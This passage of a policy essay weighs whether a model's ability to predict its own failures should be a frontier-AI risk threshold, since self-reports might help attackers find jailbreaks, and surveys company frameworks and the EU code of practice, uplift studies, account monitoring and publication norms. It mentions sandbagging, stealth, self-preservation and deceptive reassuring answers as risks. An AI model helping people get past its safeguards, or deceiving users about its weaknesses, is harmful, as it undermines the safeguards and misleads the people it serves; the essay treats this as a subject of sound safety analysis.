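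The code also applies only to risks specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A small model trained to predict its own failures would normally fall outside this class.

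| | Ability to predict its own failures | Situational awareness | Automated search for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not among the research areas it lists | Not listed by name, but sandbagging is a research area | Not among the research areas it lists |
| Anthropic | Absent | No threshold | No threshold; red-teaming is a safeguard |
| Google | Absent | Tracked level, combined with stealth | No threshold; red-teaming is a way to test safeguards |
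| EU code | Arguably part of "self-reasoning", a source of risk | Part of "self-reasoning" | No entry, but companies must test safeguards against jailbreaks |

### Four ways to treat self-knowledge

A company could set a separate threshold for self-knowledge, test each model before release and add safeguards to any that exceed it. The case for this is that companies release models with dangerous abilities on the assumption that safeguards will hold, and a model that could tell people how to get past its safeguards would weaken that assumption for every kind of misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks. Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is a precedent, because those abilities matter only because they weaken control. Google does not propose extending that level to models that help people jailbreak them.

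A more modest option is to include self-reports in tests of a model's safeguards. Red-teamers would receive the model's account of its own weaknesses, and the company would count any extra jailbreaks they found when deciding whether the model was safe to release. Much of this would fit the existing rules. Google already considers how often a model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks. The EU code requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. If real attackers can ask a model where it is weak, a test that omits this step is too easy. The code lists activations, raw output scores and chain of thought among the things evaluators may need, but it does not mention self-reports.

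Alternatively, a company could promote self-knowledge as a safety property. It would then set a minimum level instead of a maximum, for example by requiring an agent to warn of most of the tasks it will fail. Most people who ask a model about its limits want to know whether to rely on it. Pres and colleagues hold a similar view in *Position*, since they expect a model that describes itself consistently to be easier to oversee. Zeng and colleagues, who are more cautious, want to improve self-modeling but advise people to check every self-report before acting on it.

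The last option is not to treat self-knowledge as a separate risk. Capable attackers already succeed without self-reports, and another model can often predict the target's behavior as well as the target can. Any model whose jailbreak would be a disaster should already have reached some other threshold, so it will get strong safeguards anyway. A new category would also take up evaluators' time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and spending them on a minor hazard leaves less time for a serious one. Google and Anthropic in effect take this approach, but neither argues for it, and they may not have considered the question.

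### Uplift is small, and severity comes from elsewhere

The measured uplift is too small to support a threshold. The target's diagnoses raised attack success by about six points in Kang et al.'s study, and most effects in Zeng et al.'s study were within the margin of error.

How much harm a jailbreak does depends on what else the model can do. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A jailbreak of Astra could therefore be far more serious than a jailbreak of Llama 3.1 8B, even if the two models knew themselves equally well. Roughly,

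expected harm = attacks × chance of a jailbreak × harm per jailbreak.

Self-knowledge affects how likely a jailbreak is, but existing capability thresholds are mostly based on the harm a jailbreak could cause. A threshold for self-knowledge alone would therefore flag a small, harmless model that could accurately predict its own failures. A self-knowledge threshold would make sense only for models that had already reached some other threshold.

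Those models should also have the strongest safeguards, and a small uplift can matter more against strong safeguards. Suppose self-reports add six percentage points to the success rate of each attempt. If the rate rises from 57 to 63 percent, the average number of attempts per success only falls from 1.8 to 1.6. If it rises from 1 to 7 percent, the number falls from 100 to 14. Nobody has shown that self-reports add six points against a model that resists 99 percent of attempts, but the experiments so far can't rule it out because they mostly used targets that were easy to attack. That possibility is a good reason to include self-reports in safeguard tests of the most dangerous models, even though the average uplift looks small.

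### Finding a number for a threshold

The EU code requires tiers that companies can measure, and measurability is also one of OpenAI's five criteria. Researchers can measure self-knowledge with d′, calibration or the skill score from the self-modeling benchmark, but none of these would make a good security threshold.

Every such score depends on the model's behavior as well as its self-knowledge, because a model whose answers change often is harder to predict. The skill score only partly corrects for this. Zeng and colleagues suggest a more realistic test, which would search for prompt changes that expose each model's blind spots. They point out that the results would be harder to compare between models, because each model would face different questions. That would be acceptable for red-teaming, but not for setting a threshold, which has to mean the same thing for every model.

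Self-knowledge is also hard to measure in robust models, where it might help an attacker most, because they fail so rarely. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, collecting even 20 failures takes about 200,000 attempts. If it never fails during testing, neither the share of failures it predicted nor d′ can be calculated.

Training can also change the score a lot. On the hint task used by Li and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 8.9 to 83.4 percent. A model could therefore score below the threshold before release and exceed it after a customer fine-tunes it. Under the code, evaluators are supposed to use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities, and Google warns that other actors may put much more effort into this than its own assessors do. To test self-knowledge properly, a company might have to train a version of the model with the accurate self-knowledge it considers a risk.

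Measuring uplift directly avoids most of these problems. The company would run the same safeguard test with and without self-reports and count the extra successes. It would not need to know whether the model was introspecting, retrieving a fact or guessing well. The test would need hundreds of audits to detect a modest effect, but its result would be in the units that a release decision uses. No comparable result supports a threshold for self-knowledge. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed even its existing thresholds.

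### Is it separate from general capability?

If self-knowledge rose with general capability, companies could monitor general capability instead. Comparisons between a target and an outside predictor partly support this. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a predictor's success at these questions depends at least as much on its general ability as on whether it is predicting itself.

Tracking general capability may not be enough, mainly because a developer can train self-knowledge on purpose without building a larger model. The same self-modeling training raised the average self-modeling skill of Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters (learned numbers). The gains were small, and a 4-billion-parameter model has few dangerous abilities to unlock, so the concern is a frontier model that has also had this training.

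That suggests companies should repeat the safeguard tests whenever they train an existing model to report on itself. Google already reassesses a new version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for calling the risk acceptable. A company could treat self-report training as a possible change of this kind without deciding how much self-knowledge is too much. The tests might also catch side effects, such as the slight rise in misconduct that Zeng and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B.

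### What suppression would cost

A company that made its models worse at describing themselves would lose the reports its auditors use to find and repair weaknesses. Its customers would also lose, because they need an honest answer when they ask an agent whether it can safely reorganize their company's files. The ability to give that answer may be hard to separate from the ability to tell an attacker which files the agent would handle badly.

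The method of suppression also matters. A company could train a model to decline questions about its weaknesses, which leaves the person who asked no worse informed than before. Training it to give reassuring but false answers would be much worse, because the company would be creating a risk the code already recognizes in order to reduce a speculative one. The code lists the tendency to deceive among its sources of risk, and defines deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others.

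It could instead keep two versions, a public model that declines detailed questions about how to defeat its safeguards and an internal model that answers them. The code already requires companies to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is similar to one that a company has shown to be safe. Evaluators could then question that version about the public one, although its answers might be less accurate because the two versions behave slightly differently.

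Self-knowledge belongs in safeguard tests for now, judging by uplift, severity, measurement, separability and what would be lost by suppressing it. Companies can also promote it for internal auditing without offering the same reports to everyone. A threshold for self-knowledge would become reasonable if self-reports clearly helped attackers against a well-defended model and an outside predictor's reports did not. If self-reports still added nothing in large tests on such models, it would be better not to treat self-knowledge separately.

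### Limiting what outsiders can ask

Companies could also restrict access to self-reports without changing the model's abilities. The mildest measure is to shorten explanations of refusals. In the earlier example with 20 possible causes, withholding an explanation that was right half the time would make the attacker run an average of 4.5 extra tests per refusal. Current models' explanations are probably right less often than that, so withholding them would give even less protection.

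Withholding the reasons for refusals would hurt harmless users. If a service receives 1,000 harmless requests for every attack and wrongly refuses 2 percent of them, it turns away 20 legitimate requests per attack, and the people who made them need to know what to change. A sensible compromise is to name the rule that the request seems to break, but not the words that triggered the refusal.

Limiting repeated self-queries would do little on its own. With the accurate predictor from the cost model, an attacker asks the target for 112 predictions and makes 13 attempts per success. Without predictions, the attacker makes 100 attempts per success. If a company allowed only 20 self-queries per account per day, the attacker could spread them over six accounts, or skip them and make the 100 attempts. A limit on self-queries therefore helps only if the company also limits failed attempts, and a good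 limit on failed attempts provides most of the protection.

Researchers would reach the limit sooner. Gondil's study needed about 900 predictions from each model, which would take about 45 days at 20 a day. A company could exempt people it has vetted, as Anthropic already exempts trusted users from some of its filters.

Monitoring accounts seems more promising, because repeated questions about weaknesses are more suspicious when the same account has also had a string of requests refused. Google lists account moderation, user verification and jailbreak detection among its possible safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also includes monitoring, along with sandboxing and safeguards that block harmful use.

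Attackers are rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag other people. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the monitor flags 90 percent of attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 other users. About 11 of every 12 flagged accounts would belong to innocent people, many of whom might be students, journalists or safety researchers. The company should therefore examine flagged accounts rather than close them automatically.

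Monitoring also adds compute overhead, which Constantin reported to be about 20 percent for OpenAI's new monitoring. A company would hardly accept that overhead just to catch questions about self-knowledge. If it already monitors for other kinds of misuse, checking for these questions too should take much less additional compute.

When people run a model on their own computers, nobody can limit or monitor the questions they ask it. A developer can delay publishing the weights, which the EU code gives as an example of a safety measure. The delay is useful only if the developer uses the time to question the model and fix the problems this reveals. Delay also holds up outside research, because much of what researchers know about self-knowledge comes from open-weight models, which they can retrain and examine from the inside.

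The value of all these measures also depends on what other companies do. Google warns that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Restricting access to self-reports is a good example, since an attacker who cannot question one company's model may learn nearly as much from a similar model that anyone can download.

### Publishing a way to train self-knowledge

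Zeng and colleagues warned that self-reports could help an attacker design a jailbreak, but they still released their evaluation and training code. They say they want other researchers to measure how far self-modeling can improve "before it is safe to lean on".

That reason is about reliability. More research would help show when developers can trust a self-report, but it would not show that attackers gain little from more reliable self-reports. Their own finding that self-reports had only small and inconsistent effects in red-teaming is a better defense of the release.

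The code still calls for some caution, because the second model that proposes changes to prompts for the training questions also revises changes that don't have the intended effect. This is an attack search with a mostly harmless goal. One part of the training data goes further, using long conversations about 20 kinds of concerning behavior, such as self-preservation. In these conversations, the second model looks for changes that move the target's misconduct score from one half of the scale to the other.

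However, attackers already have stronger tools of this kind, and holding back the recipe would not have kept it secret for long. The paper describes the method, and training Llama 3.1 8B took only about 1,100 to 1,300 examples for each type of question. The method requires many samples of the target model's behavior and a way to fine-tune that model. People who have the weights can meet both requirements most easily, and they can usually remove the safeguards directly.

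Publication was therefore reasonable given the evidence at the time. It also lets others check whether self-modeling training makes models behave worse, which developers need to know before they use that training in a product. A more cautious team could have released the benchmark first and the training code later, since the benchmark measures the ability without increasing it.

Two existing practices could guide the publication of riskier results. Under the EU code, a company cannot delay an outside evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days without an exceptional reason, such as a material increase in systemic risk. Anthropic may remove dangerous details from its public risk reports, but it discloses each removal and tries to give a brief reason. Researchers who found a highly effective way to extract weaknesses from a leading model could follow both practices by giving the developer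 a fixed period for repairs, then publishing the result without the details attackers need.

### Removing a dangerous ability in training

A developer could also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability during training. The EU code lists filtering the training data as an example of a safety measure. For instance, a company could leave out documents about cyberattacks to make its model worse at hacking.

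Filtering might not remove the ability entirely, because a capable model can presumably work out some of what the missing documents would have taught it. If the company published the weights, others could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Self-knowledge would probably be harder to suppress this way. A developer can recognize a document about cyberattacks, but no comparable collection of documents describes the weaknesses of a model that has not been trained yet. Removing everything written about language models and jailbreaks might make the model worse at guessing its own weaknesses, but it would also make the model less useful for safety research, and an attacker could ask another model that had been trained on the removed material.

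The reasons for suppressing self-knowledge are also weaker than those for suppressing hacking ability. Hacking ability can cause severe harm directly, and a company can test the model on hacking tasks to measure what the filtering achieved. Nobody has shown that self-knowledge is dangerous in a comparable way.

### Waiting for better safeguards

A company can also hold back a whole model. Under the EU code, a company that finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable has to improve its safeguards and reassess the risks before releasing the model. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing development or release to make its models safer, even where its policy does not require a pause.

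Under the EU rule, release depends on the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, whatever its source. Self-knowledge would delay a model only if it helped people get past the safeguards, and a company could check this by giving its red-teamers the model's self-reports before release. Holding back a model also deprives every legitimate user of it, and the small effects measured so far would not justify doing so because of self-knowledge alone.
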